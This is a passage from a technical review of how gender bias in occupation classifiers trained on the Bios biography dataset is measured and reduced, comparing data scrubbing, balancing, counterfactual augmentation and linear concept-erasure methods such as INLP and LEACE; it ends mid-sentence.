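Many researchers test debiasing methods only with intrinsic measures, which is useful only if a better score leads to fairer results. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether it does with hundreds of models. They made word vectors more or less biased, measured them with WEAT, and then used them for coreference resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. No relationship held across all conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec vectors in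 coreference, but vectors from fastText, a similar method, showed no correlation on that task.

Word choice in the tests explains some of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the task data, so that both measures covered the same bias. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech.

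Both studies used word vectors that are the same in every sentence, unlike BERT's. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 contextual models and found no dependable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias measures, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy test data. Orgad and Belinkov found that an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with task bias in earlier work barely predicted it when they calculated the measure on WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data ($r^2=0.025$).

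Intrinsic measures also give conflicting results. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied several debiasing methods to BERT-large. One was Context-debias, which retrains the model so that vectors for words like "nurse" are at right angles to those for gendered words. It greatly reduced bias as measured by SEAT but increased it on a score based on pronoun probabilities. Sent-Debias did the reverse, increasing bias on SEAT and reducing it on the pronoun score.

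Tokpo and colleagues also criticise Steed and colleagues for evaluating Sent-Debias with a pronoun score. Sent-Debias changes vectors only after the model has computed them, so it can make "she" and "he" look alike at the output while the association with "nurse" remains inside the model. The score then falls without much change to the stereotype. This objection isn't conclusive, because a version of the score that predicts the occupation from the pronoun also favoured Sent-Debias. If Tokpo and colleagues are right, the Sent-Debias experiment removed little bias before fine-tuning, so it is a poor test of whether bias transfers. The random-weights experiment doesn't have this problem.

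### What a score near zero proves

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, report one of the largest improvements in an intrinsic score. Their measure, MALoR, uses 51 template sentences and 60 occupations. For each occupation $j$, it averages the log ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she" over the templates $i$. It then ignores the sign and averages over the occupations:

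$$\text{MALoR}=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\left|\frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

BERT-base initially scored 1.27, meaning one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other. Hossain and colleagues then continued its pre-training on news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and an occupation, adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. This is called counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). The score fell to 0.08, a typical ratio of less than 1.06.

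The treatment clearly changed how BERT fills in these blanks. But Hossain and colleagues chose the training sentences using the same 60 occupations that appear in the test, and trained on fewer than 7,000 sentences, repeated 200 times, so the low score might not extend to other occupations. The list includes nurse and surgeon but not dentist, pastor or rapper, which are all in Bios. "His" and "her" needed a separate round of training on different sentences.

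MALoR also does not correct for a model's general preference for one pronoun, whereas the pronoun ranking score does. A model that assigned "he" twice the probability of "she" for every occupation would score 1, even though it treated nurses and surgeons the same. Some of the fall from 1.27 may therefore reflect a weaker general preference for "he" rather than weaker occupational stereotypes.

Hossain and colleagues tested the treated models on only one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. BERT-base's accuracy stayed at about 92%, so the he–she treatment did not damage its performance on that task. But this test doesn't show whether the treatment would make an occupation classifier miss fewer female surgeons.

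Existing evidence on Bios gives little reason to expect that a MALoR of 0.08 would reduce bias after fine-tuning. Tokpo and colleagues tested several intrinsic methods, including versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large pre-trained with CDA, and none consistently reduced bias after fine-tuning. They could also still detect gender information in the debiased models with a probe. In the Steed experiment, even a model with random weights, which had no stereotypes to begin with, learned the usual pattern from the biographies. To show that a MALoR of 0.08 helps, someone would have to fine-tune the treated and untreated encoders on the same biographies and compare their TPR gaps for all 28 occupations.

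## Does changing the training data remove the gaps or hide them?

Since the labelled biographies alone can produce the bias, an engineer might change them before fine-tuning. The usual methods are scrubbing, which deletes explicit gender indicators; balancing, which equalizes the number of women and men in each occupation; and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds gender-swapped copies of the biographies.

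### What each method does to Nancy Lee's biography

The scrubbing that De-Arteaga and colleagues used deletes the person's first name and the words *he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, Mr, Mrs* and *Ms*. Without its first sentence, the nurse's biography begins "She graduated from Lehigh University" and later continues "Nancy has years of experience". Scrubbing deletes only "She" and "Nancy". If the biography mentioned a husband, the word "husband" would stay. About nine in ten nurses in the training data would still be women.

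Balancing changes the mix of men and women in the training set without editing Nancy's text. Subsampling keeps all 1,735 male nurses and a random 1,735 of the 17,236 female nurses, so Nancy's biography has about a one in ten chance of staying. Oversampling keeps her biography and repeats each male nurse's about ten times.

Subsampling also changes the relative sizes of the occupations. It discards about 82% of the nurses but only about 10% of the professors, who are close to evenly split, so nurses become rarer in the training data. Reweighting avoids this by keeping every biography and giving some of them more influence on training. The usual weight for a person of gender $g$ in occupation $y$ is

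$$w_{g,y}=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Women make up 46% of the dataset, so each male nurse would get a weight of 5.9 and each female nurse a weight of 0.5. The total weight of each occupation would stay the same.

CDA adds a second copy of Nancy's biography, also labeled *nurse*, that begins "He graduated" and has a man's name. Every nurse and every surgeon then appears once with "she" and once with "he", so the pronoun no longer helps the classifier tell the two occupations apart. CDA keeps every biography, but any word that isn't on the swap list stays the same in both copies.

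A proxy such as "husband" shows how the methods differ. Suppose it appears in 4% of women's biographies and 0.4% of men's, whatever the occupation (both figures are invented). In the original data, it then favours nurse over surgeon by

$$\frac{0.90\times 4\%+0.10\times 0.4\%}{0.146\times 4\%+0.854\times 0.4\%}\approx 3.9$$

The table gives the factor by which each word, taken alone, multiplies the odds of nurse over surgeon after each treatment.

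| Training data | "she" | "husband" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Scrubbed | absent | 3.9 |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 |
| CDA, swapping only names and pronouns | 1 | 3.9 |

In the original data, "husband" adds almost no information once the classifier has "she". Scrubbing and CDA remove the information in the pronoun, so "husband" becomes useful as a proxy for gender. Balancing neutralises every such proxy, including those nobody has identified.

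But balancing works this well only if a word's use depends on gender alone. If female surgeons have different specialties from male surgeons, a balanced training set will still contain that difference.

### Scrubbing in the original study

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their three classifiers with and without the explicit indicators. Removing the indicators made the gaps smaller and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but some occupations still had very large gaps. The gap-share correlation, which had been between 0.82 and 0.86, fell only to 0.71 for averaged word vectors and 0.74 for the other two classifiers.

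They compare scrubbing to the curtain that orchestras use in auditions. The jury can still hear a candidate's shoes, which can hint at gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. The comparison fits words like "husband", but it fits specialisms less well, because a word that describes a surgeon's work is part of what the classifier is supposed to use.

### Testing for hidden bias

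A classifier can have small gaps because its encoder no longer represents gender, or because its classification layer makes little use of gender information that is still there. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested which of these happens. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original, oversampled, subsampled and scrubbed versions of Bios, with ten random seeds for each, and evaluated every model on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

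They then measured how easily a linear probe could read gender from each encoder's CLS vectors. A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe may memorise its training data, so they used a measure called *compression* that also reflects how quickly the probe learns. The probe trains on 2% of the data and predicts the genders in the next portion, then trains on 3% and predicts again, and so on up to the full set. Each prediction costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct gender. If $L$ is the total cost for $n$ people, then

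$$\text{Compression}=\frac{n}{L}$$

Encoding each person's gender with a 50% guess takes one bit per person, which is a compression of 1. The ordinary fine-tuned model had a compression of 4.12, or about a quarter of a bit per person. RoBERTa had a compression of 10.12 before fine-tuning, so learning to predict occupations had already made gender harder to extract.

Finally, they froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new classification layer on the *original* data. If the vectors still contain usable gender information, the new layer can learn to use it, and the gaps should return. In the table, "before" and "after" refer to this retraining, and the average gaps are the paper's sums divided by 28.

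| Training data for the encoder | Compression | Gap-share correlation, before | After | Average TPR gap (points), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Subsampling was clearly the best method when judged on the finished classifier. It cut the average gap by a third, and accuracy stayed at 86.1%. But after retraining, the gap-share correlation rose from 0.32 back to 0.70. Scrubbing had a smaller effect at first and lowered accuracy by one point, but its effect lasted after retraining.

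Compared with the untreated model, subsampling lowered the average gap by 2.8 points before retraining and 1.1 points after it. About 40% of the improvement therefore remained, so Orgad and colleagues are slightly too harsh in calling it "primarily cosmetic".

The paper's main table misprints some of the separation and sufficiency figures. For scrubbing after retraining, it gives a separation of 2.56 and a sufficiency of 0.81, but the full results in the appendix give 0.27 and 5.24, both little changed from before retraining. For subsampling after retraining, the main table gives a sufficiency of 1.32, where the appendix has 8.37. This error matters more because sufficiency was 1.22 before retraining, so the printed figure makes it seem that subsampling's improvement lasted, when most of it disappeared.

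### Why the methods behave differently

Orgad and colleagues also trained only the classification layer, on top of a frozen RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. Subsampling lowered the average gap from 11.0 points to 5.8, and oversampling to 5.5. The encoder was the same in every case, so the whole improvement came from the last layer. When the training set is balanced, gender does little to help that layer predict occupation, even if it is easy to read from the vectors.

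Oversampling worked well with the frozen encoder but poorly with fine-tuning, where it also doubled the compression. Memorisation could explain this. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs, so the model would have processed each male nurse's biography about a hundred times. A large encoder can memorise those biographies without learning to recognise male nurses in general, while a single linear layer has much less capacity to memorise. Orgad and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated examples may encourage the model to learn correlations with gender.

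Scrubbing did not help the frozen model. Its average gap was 11.3 points, and its gaps in false positive rates grew. One possible reason is that the training text was scrubbed but the test text still contained pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a classifier trained on scrubbed text gave more attention to "she" when the word later appeared in its input. Whatever the cause here, anyone who trains on scrubbed biographies should scrub new ones the same way before classifying them.

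Scrubbing also left some gender information in the fine-tuned encoder. A probe identified gender correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% on unscrubbed data. To find the source, Orgad and colleagues repeatedly trained a bag-of-words model to predict gender and deleted the ten most informative words for each gender. "Husband" ranked first for women, although the paper's description of scrubbing lists it among the words removed, so the actual list was probably shorter.

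Among nurses, the most informative words for women included "husband" and "midwife", and those for men included "emergency", "mental" and "forces". Words like "midwife" and "emergency" suggest that the women and men in Bios do somewhat different kinds of nursing. Deleting them would hide gender a little better but would also remove evidence that the person is a nurse.

### When hidden bias matters

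If a company deploys the subsampled classifier unchanged, recruiters benefit from the smaller gaps. The gender information in the vectors doesn't harm them as long as the last layer makes little use of it.

The retraining test matters when someone replaces that layer. A company might add occupations, update the layer with recent biographies, or publish the encoder for others to use. Those users would probably train on unbalanced data, since most labour markets are unbalanced, and much of the bias would return even with the encoder unchanged. An engineer who publishes an encoder as "debiased" should therefore run this test as well as report the encoder's gaps.

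Measuring compression takes less work than retraining the layer, but it doesn't give a very precise warning. Across the RoBERTa models, compression explained only 5% of the variation in the summed TPR gaps before retraining and 45% after it. For DeBERTa, another BERT-style model, it explained 20% after retraining. Compression also failed to predict gaps in false positive rates. The subsampled models had the largest of these gaps after retraining, although their compression was lower than that of the untreated models. Where the original training data are available, retraining the layer is a more direct check.

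### The conflicting result on balancing

Steed and colleagues also balanced Bios by gender before fine-tuning RoBERTa, and they concluded that balancing made little difference. In each occupation, they removed biographies of the more common gender, repeated biographies of the less common one, or did both. The log TPR ratios with and without full balancing had a correlation of 0.94 across the 28 occupations.

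Like their other correlations, this one doesn't measure the size of the bias, so every gap could have shrunk by the same proportion without changing it. But proportional shrinkage can't reconcile the two studies, because Orgad and colleagues found that subsampling also changed which occupations had the largest gaps. Otherwise, their gap-share correlation would have stayed at 0.76.

In an appendix, Steed and colleagues plot each occupation's bias as undersampling removes more and more of the pronoun imbalance. They call the effect small in the caption but don't give the sizes as numbers. In their regressions, the coefficient on an occupation's share of women was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.82 for the balanced ones. That coefficient shouldn't have risen if balancing had reduced the bias as fast as it reduced the imbalance.

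The most likely explanation is that Steed and colleagues started from text already scrubbed of names and pronouns, the strongest gender signals, so balancing could only act on the signals that remained. Orgad and colleagues subsampled full biographies, where balancing could stop the classifier from using names and pronouns.

This can't be the whole answer, because balancing should also neutralise proxies such as "husband". If balancing had little effect on scrubbed text, most of the remaining gap probably came from something it doesn't change, perhaps differences in specialism or associations from pre-training. Steed and colleagues favour the pre-training explanation, noting that changing how often a word occurs doesn't change the sentences around it. An experiment that tested scrubbed and full text with both balanced and unbalanced data, and reported all 28 gaps for each combination, could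 show how much scrubbing and balancing each contribute.

### Swapped copies

The calculation with "husband" suggests that CDA should stop a classifier from reacting to pronouns but leave much of the ordinary TPR gap. Chen and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned BERT on Bios. CDA reduced the swap gap, which measures how predictions change when the gendered words change, but was not effective at reducing the ordinary gap. Resampling and reweighting reduced the ordinary gap the most. Combining CDA with one of these methods gave the best overall results.

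They also point out that most earlier papers on CDA tested it only by swapping words. This test strongly favours CDA, because training on swapped copies trains the model to ignore exactly those words. They found only one exception, a study of toxic-comment classifiers by Garg and colleagues, which found a trade-off between the two kinds of measure.

*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) changes the gender information in a biography's representation and turns the result back into text, so the new copy can differ in more than names and pronouns. On Bios, classifiers trained with these copies had a lower RMS gap than classifiers trained on scrubbed biographies, and accuracy didn't fall.

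*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) adds altered vectors, rather than altered texts, to the training set. The gap-share correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.69, but the average TPR gap fell only from 7.0 to 6.0 points. That average gives large occupations more weight, so it depends heavily on the gap for professors.

Orgad and colleagues applied CDA only to coreference resolution, so it is unknown whether its effect on Bios would persist in the retraining test. In coreference resolution, CDA reduced the difference in score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. After they retrained the final layers on the original data, the difference was 3.7, compared with 6.1 for the untreated model, so more than half of the benefit lasted. This is encouraging, but biographies are a harder case than these test sentences, which are short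 and contain few proxies.

An engineer can also use swapped copies when classifying a biography, instead of during training. Matton and colleagues have a language model write a "she" and a "he" version of each text, then average the classifier's predictions for the two. For the earlier biography that favoured surgeon over nurse by 3 to 1, the classifier gave *surgeon* a probability of 96% with "he" and 33% with "she". The plain average is 64% whichever version the classifier is given, so a woman and a man with this biography get the same label.

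The plain average isn't quite right, because the probability without the pronoun should be 75%. Matton and colleagues prove that the correct weights are the probabilities of each gender given the rest of the text. In this example, the weights are 67% for "he" and 33% for "she", which give an average of 75%. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, plain averaging still ranks people in the correct order.

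In tests with six language models, the method for choosing between the two kinds of weights often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data. It doesn't require labelled data or access to the model's parameters. But its assumptions don't fully hold on Bios, where any proxies the rewriting leaves in place can still affect the prediction.

### Scrubbing against adversarial training in recruitment

Scrubbing did better in a test on scoring job applicants. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared it with adversarial training, which penalises a model when a second classifier can predict gender from its vectors. The test used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography and structured information such as education and experience.

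Each CV in FairCVdb has an unbiased suitability score and a gender-biased one. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would have to, and used the unbiased scores to check which candidates belonged in the top 100. They tested nine text encoders, keeping each one frozen and training only a small network on top.

The BERT results below are numbers of people, converted from the paper's ratios and percentages assuming that women were the minority in each top 100. By the unbiased scores, the true top 100 contained 51 women and 49 men.

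| Training with BERT vectors | Women in predicted top 100 | Of the 51 best women, found | Of the 49 best men, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, ordinary | 21 | 20 | 45 |
| Full text, adversarial | 26 | 25 | 46 |
| Scrubbed text, ordinary | 42 | 34 | 40 |
| Scrubbed text, adversarial | 43 | 35 | 45 |

With scrubbing, the classifier found 14 more of the best women than with ordinary training on the full text, compared with 5 more for adversarial training. Scrubbing also brought the score distributions for women and men closer together, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them from 0.217 to 0.023, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.131. Across all nine encoders, scrubbing alone gave a lower divergence and a more balanced top 100 than adversarial training on the full text. For eight of the nine, it also gave a smaller gap between the share of the best women found and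 the share of the best men found.

The contrast was usually smaller than it was with BERT. RoBERTa found 35 of the best women and 44 of the best men with adversarial training on the full text, and 34 and 39 with scrubbing. The gap between women and men was smaller with scrubbing because the model found fewer of the men.

Combining scrubbing and adversarial training with BERT found 80 of the true top 100, more than either method alone. But adding adversarial training to scrubbed text helped some encoders more than others, and for some the fairness measures got worse. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested each final model once, so differences of two or three people could easily be due to chance.

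Scrubbing may have worked better here than on Bios because FairCVdb's designers added the bias themselves. They made a biased version of the scores for otherwise identical CVs, so a model that can't identify the women has difficulty reproducing the bias. Scrubbing lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from at least 97% to between 75% and 80%, depending on the encoder. On Bios, the labels are people's real occupations, and the women and men in an occupation may differ in the work they describe. A real employer's records could contain both biased scores and differences in the work described, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys say that their results need checking on real recruitment data before anyone relies on them.

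## Can a model be made to ignore gender?

Scrubbing and balancing change the biographies that a classifier learns from. An engineer can instead change the model. Concept erasure alters the encoder's vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict gender from them. Another method adds a penalty during training, either for gender information in the vectors or for unequal results.

### Projecting gender away

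Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a popular erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works on the vectors from a finished encoder:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It computes a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and a positive score means "woman".
2. Remove each vector's component along $\mathbf{w}$, so that this classifier's score becomes zero for everyone.
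3. Train a new gender classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the more common gender.
4. Keep the encoder frozen and retrain the classification layer on the altered vectors.

If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, step 2 replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$P\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$$

The result lies in the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors with a score of zero.

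Suppose each biography's vector has only two numbers. The first is the occupation score, where positive values mean nurse and negative values mean surgeon. The gender classifier has $\mathbf{w}=(0.6, 0.8)$.

| Person | Vector before | Gender score | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Male nurse | (−0.5, −1) | −1.1 | (0.16, −0.12) |

Before the projection, the classifier labels the man a surgeon. Afterwards, it labels both people nurses, and both have a gender score of zero. But the woman's nurse score drops from 2 to 0.8 because the gender direction overlaps with the occupation score. Another female nurse who started with the same gender score and a nurse score of 1 would drop to −0.2, and the classifier would label her a surgeon.

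One projection is rarely enough, because each vector has 768 numbers and many directions carry some information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds for BERT. Each round removes one dimension, so at least 468 remained.

They also changed step 1, training the gender classifier in each round on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation. TPR gaps depend on differences within an occupation, and a gender classifier that fails on the whole dataset may still succeed among nurses. Over 300 rounds, each occupation would come up about eleven times.

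The table gives their results on Bios, with names and pronouns left in the text.

| Representation | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) | Gap-share correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word occurrences | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| Averaged word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| Frozen BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP cut BERT's RMS gap almost in half but lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. That is a large drop, since a classifier using only word occurrences was already more accurate than the treated BERT.

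Applying the projection $P$ to a linear layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ gives the same scores as applying it to the layer's weights $W$, because $W(P\mathbf{x})=(WP)\mathbf{x}$. Erasure can therefore be treated as an edit to the weights. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to check which words' weights changed most in the word-occurrence classifier. The top four were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but some other words high on the list had no obvious link to gender. On average, the weights of gender-biased words changed only 1.23 times as much as those of the whole vocabulary, so INLP altered a lot besides gender.

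### Why erasing gender doesn't equalise TPRs

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a later erasure method of the same name, proves exactly when linear erasure has succeeded. No linear classifier can do better than ignoring the vectors if, and only if, the average vector for women equals the average vector for men:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid\text{woman}]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid\text{man}]$$

One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average for both groups, so none is useful for separating them.

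This condition compares all women with all men, whereas equality of opportunity compares female nurses with male nurses. The two can conflict. Suppose 400 of 500 women are nurses and 100 are surgeons, and the numbers are reversed for 500 men. A classifier that gives every nurse a score of +1 and every surgeon −1 makes no mistakes and has no TPR gap. But the women's average score is +0.6 and the men's is −0.6, so the score predicts gender and an erasure method has to change it.

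Lowering every woman's score by 0.6 and raising every man's by 0.6 would equalise the averages. Female nurses would then score 0.4 and male nurses 1.6, so the classifier would be more likely to miss a female nurse than a male one when the biography is ambiguous. It would also be more likely to miss a male surgeon (−0.4) than a female one (−1.6) in such cases. Erasure would introduce a gender difference within each occupation that wasn't there before.

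Requiring equal averages within each occupation as well doesn't solve this. If all nurses average $a$ and all surgeons average $b$, then equal averages for women and men mean

$$0.8a+0.2b=0.2a+0.8b$$

which is true only if $a=b$. The average score would no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons at all. This is why erasure can delete information about occupation: when women and men have different jobs, information about a person's job is also information about their gender.

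INLP's single-occupation variant avoids the conflict by trying to equalise the averages only within occupations. But equal averages don't guarantee equal TPRs. Suppose the classifier predicts "surgeon" when the score is positive. If half of the female surgeons score +3, the other half score −1, and every male surgeon scores +1, then both groups average +1, but the TPR is 50% for the women and 100% for the men.

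Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of fairness doesn't in general correspond to equality of opportunity, although the two occurred together in their tests. A guarantee about linear classifiers also doesn't fully cover the model's predictions, because the classification layer picks the highest of 28 scores, which is not a linear operation.

### One projection instead of hundreds

Later methods calculate the gender direction directly instead of training hundreds of classifiers. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds and removes the directions in which the vectors' covariance with gender is largest. For BERT on Bios, this took 0.35 seconds, while INLP took 35 minutes.

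Removing two directions with SAL lowered the RMS gap from 21 points to 9, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. In the same test, INLP lowered the gap to 6 points, but accuracy fell to 69%. Removing only one direction with SAL left a gap of 17 points. This is surprising, because with two genders the covariance should give a single direction, the difference between the two average vectors. The vectors probably weren't centred on zero, in which case the first direction mostly reflects the average of all the biographies, and gender isn't removed until the second.

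Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, remove the difference between the averages directly. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the women's average vector minus the men's, their *mean projection* is

$$\mathbf{x}-\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

One mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier to 50.6% accuracy on word vectors labelled male or female. INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Further rounds of INLP improved the word vectors on a word similarity test, but projections in random directions produced a similar improvement, so the extra rounds seem to have helped by removing dimensions in general rather than by removing more gender information.

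On Bios, Haghighatkhah and colleagues didn't use a single projection. They made one for each of the 28 occupations, from the average female and male biography in that occupation. For BERT, the RMS gap was 8.3 points and accuracy was 75.2%, against 6.5 points and 74.7% in their own run of INLP. (They also report a gap of 0.1 points with word occurrences. This is probably a misprint, since the small number of female rappers in the test set would normally produce a larger RMS gap by chance alone.)

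LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the average vectors equal while moving each vector as little as possible. For two genders, its formula reduces to

$$\mathbf{x}-\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of all the vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Like mean projection, it slides each vector along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The difference is in how far. Mean projection slides the vector until nothing is left along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, including any part that has nothing to do with gender. LEACE first uses the correlations between dimensions to estimate how much of the vector's position gender accounts for, and removes only that much.

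On Bios with a frozen BERT, LEACE lowered the RMS gap from 19.8 points to 8.4 and the gap-share correlation from 0.867 to 0.392, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. These results look much better than INLP's, but they apparently come from the original classification layer. Refitting that layer to the altered vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 15.8 points. As in the retraining test on balanced data, most of the reduction in the gap disappeared once a new layer could learn to use the remaining gender information.

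INLP's figures already include a retrained layer, so the fair comparison is with LEACE's figures after refitting. All four results below use a frozen BERT, but their baselines and amounts of data differ.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after | RMS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 300, each from one occupation | 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| Mean projection | 28, one per occupation | 75.2% | about 17 → 8.3 |
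| SAL | 2, from all biographies | 78% | 21 → 9 |
| LEACE, refitted | 1, from all biographies | 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

Mean projection lost about as much accuracy as INLP while removing less than a tenth as many directions. The loss therefore seems to come from erasing gender within each occupation rather than from removing hundreds of dimensions. Erasing gender within occupations also appears to explain why both methods ended with much smaller gaps than LEACE.

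SAL doesn't fit this explanation. Like LEACE, it removed gender from the dataset as a whole, but its gap after retraining was only 9 points. Shao and colleagues used 115,000 biographies, less than a third of the dataset, which may have affected the result. Another group tested SAL on Bios and found a much smaller effect.

### Protecting information about occupation

That test comes from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their own method tries to stop erasure from deleting information about occupation. They call it SPLICE, but it is better known as SPLINCE, the name that *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses. It looks for the smallest change $P$ that satisfies two conditions:

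$$P\,\Sigma_{\mathbf{x},\text{gender}}=0\qquad P\,\Sigma_{\mathbf{x},\text{occupation}}=\Sigma_{\mathbf{x},\text{occupation}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\mathbf{x},\text{gender}}$ is the covariance between the vectors and gender. The first condition is the same as LEACE's. The second keeps the covariance between the vectors and the occupation labels unchanged.

Holstege and colleagues first tested SPLINCE on a simplified task, distinguishing professors from non-professors. They chose training biographies in which gender predicted the label more and more strongly, and test biographies in which it didn't predict the label at all. When gender matched the label 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the covariance with the professor label (measured by its squared size) and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. As gender became more predictive in training, SPLINCE's advantage over both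 methods grew, in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the group each method classified least accurately.

On the full task with 28 occupations, this advantage disappeared. The table shows their results for a fine-tuned BERT, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy, original layer | TPR gap | Accuracy, retrained layer | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
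| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

LEACE lowered the gap by about 15% with the original layer and 8% with a retrained one. SPLINCE did no better on either measure. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and occupation are less closely linked across the 28 occupations than in their simplified task.

They also prove why the methods converge after retraining. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left. If the new layer has no penalty on the size of its weights, it can undo these differences and give the same predictions whichever method was used. Protecting occupation information can therefore help only if the engineer keeps the old layer or penalises large weights in the new one.

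Keeping the old layer is normal with large language models, where SPLINCE had a clearer effect. It almost removed the effect of stereotypes on whether Llama 2 predicted "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The plumber said that". The effect of factual gender, as in "waitress", shrank with LEACE but grew by about half with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE didn't exactly preserve it.

### Why INLP's drop was larger

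INLP lowered the gap on Bios by 48%, while LEACE lowered it by 8% in a test by Holstege and colleagues. That test didn't include INLP, so this isn't a direct comparison, and several differences between the experiments favoured INLP.

INLP had more to remove because it started from a frozen BERT with an RMS gap of 18.4 points, while the fine-tuned BERT started at 14.2. Fine-tuning on occupations already makes gender harder to extract from an encoder. This probably isn't the main reason, though, because the fine-tuned model was only 81.3% accurate, about the same as a frozen one, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the encoder fairly little.

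The methods themselves also differ. With a frozen BERT and a retrained layer, LEACE lowered the gap by 20%, still less than half of INLP's reduction. LEACE equalises only the overall averages for women and men, and leaves female and male nurses distinguishable. INLP looks for such differences in each occupation in turn. It also lost more accuracy, 5.7 points compared with about one for LEACE.

INLP's results also varied across the three groups that ran it on BERT, with accuracy from 69% to 75.2% and the gap from 6 to 9.5 points. Any one group's figures are therefore a rough guide at best.

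### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can find

A neural network can often detect gender where a linear classifier can't. In the word-vector experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Hiding gender from such a network requires the women's and men's vectors to have the same distribution, not just the same average.

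Shao and colleagues tried a nonlinear version of SAL on 15,000 biographies. One variant lowered the RMS gap from 33 points to 25 without losing accuracy, but another raised it from 23 points to 31.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the two distributions as similar as possible. It measures their difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

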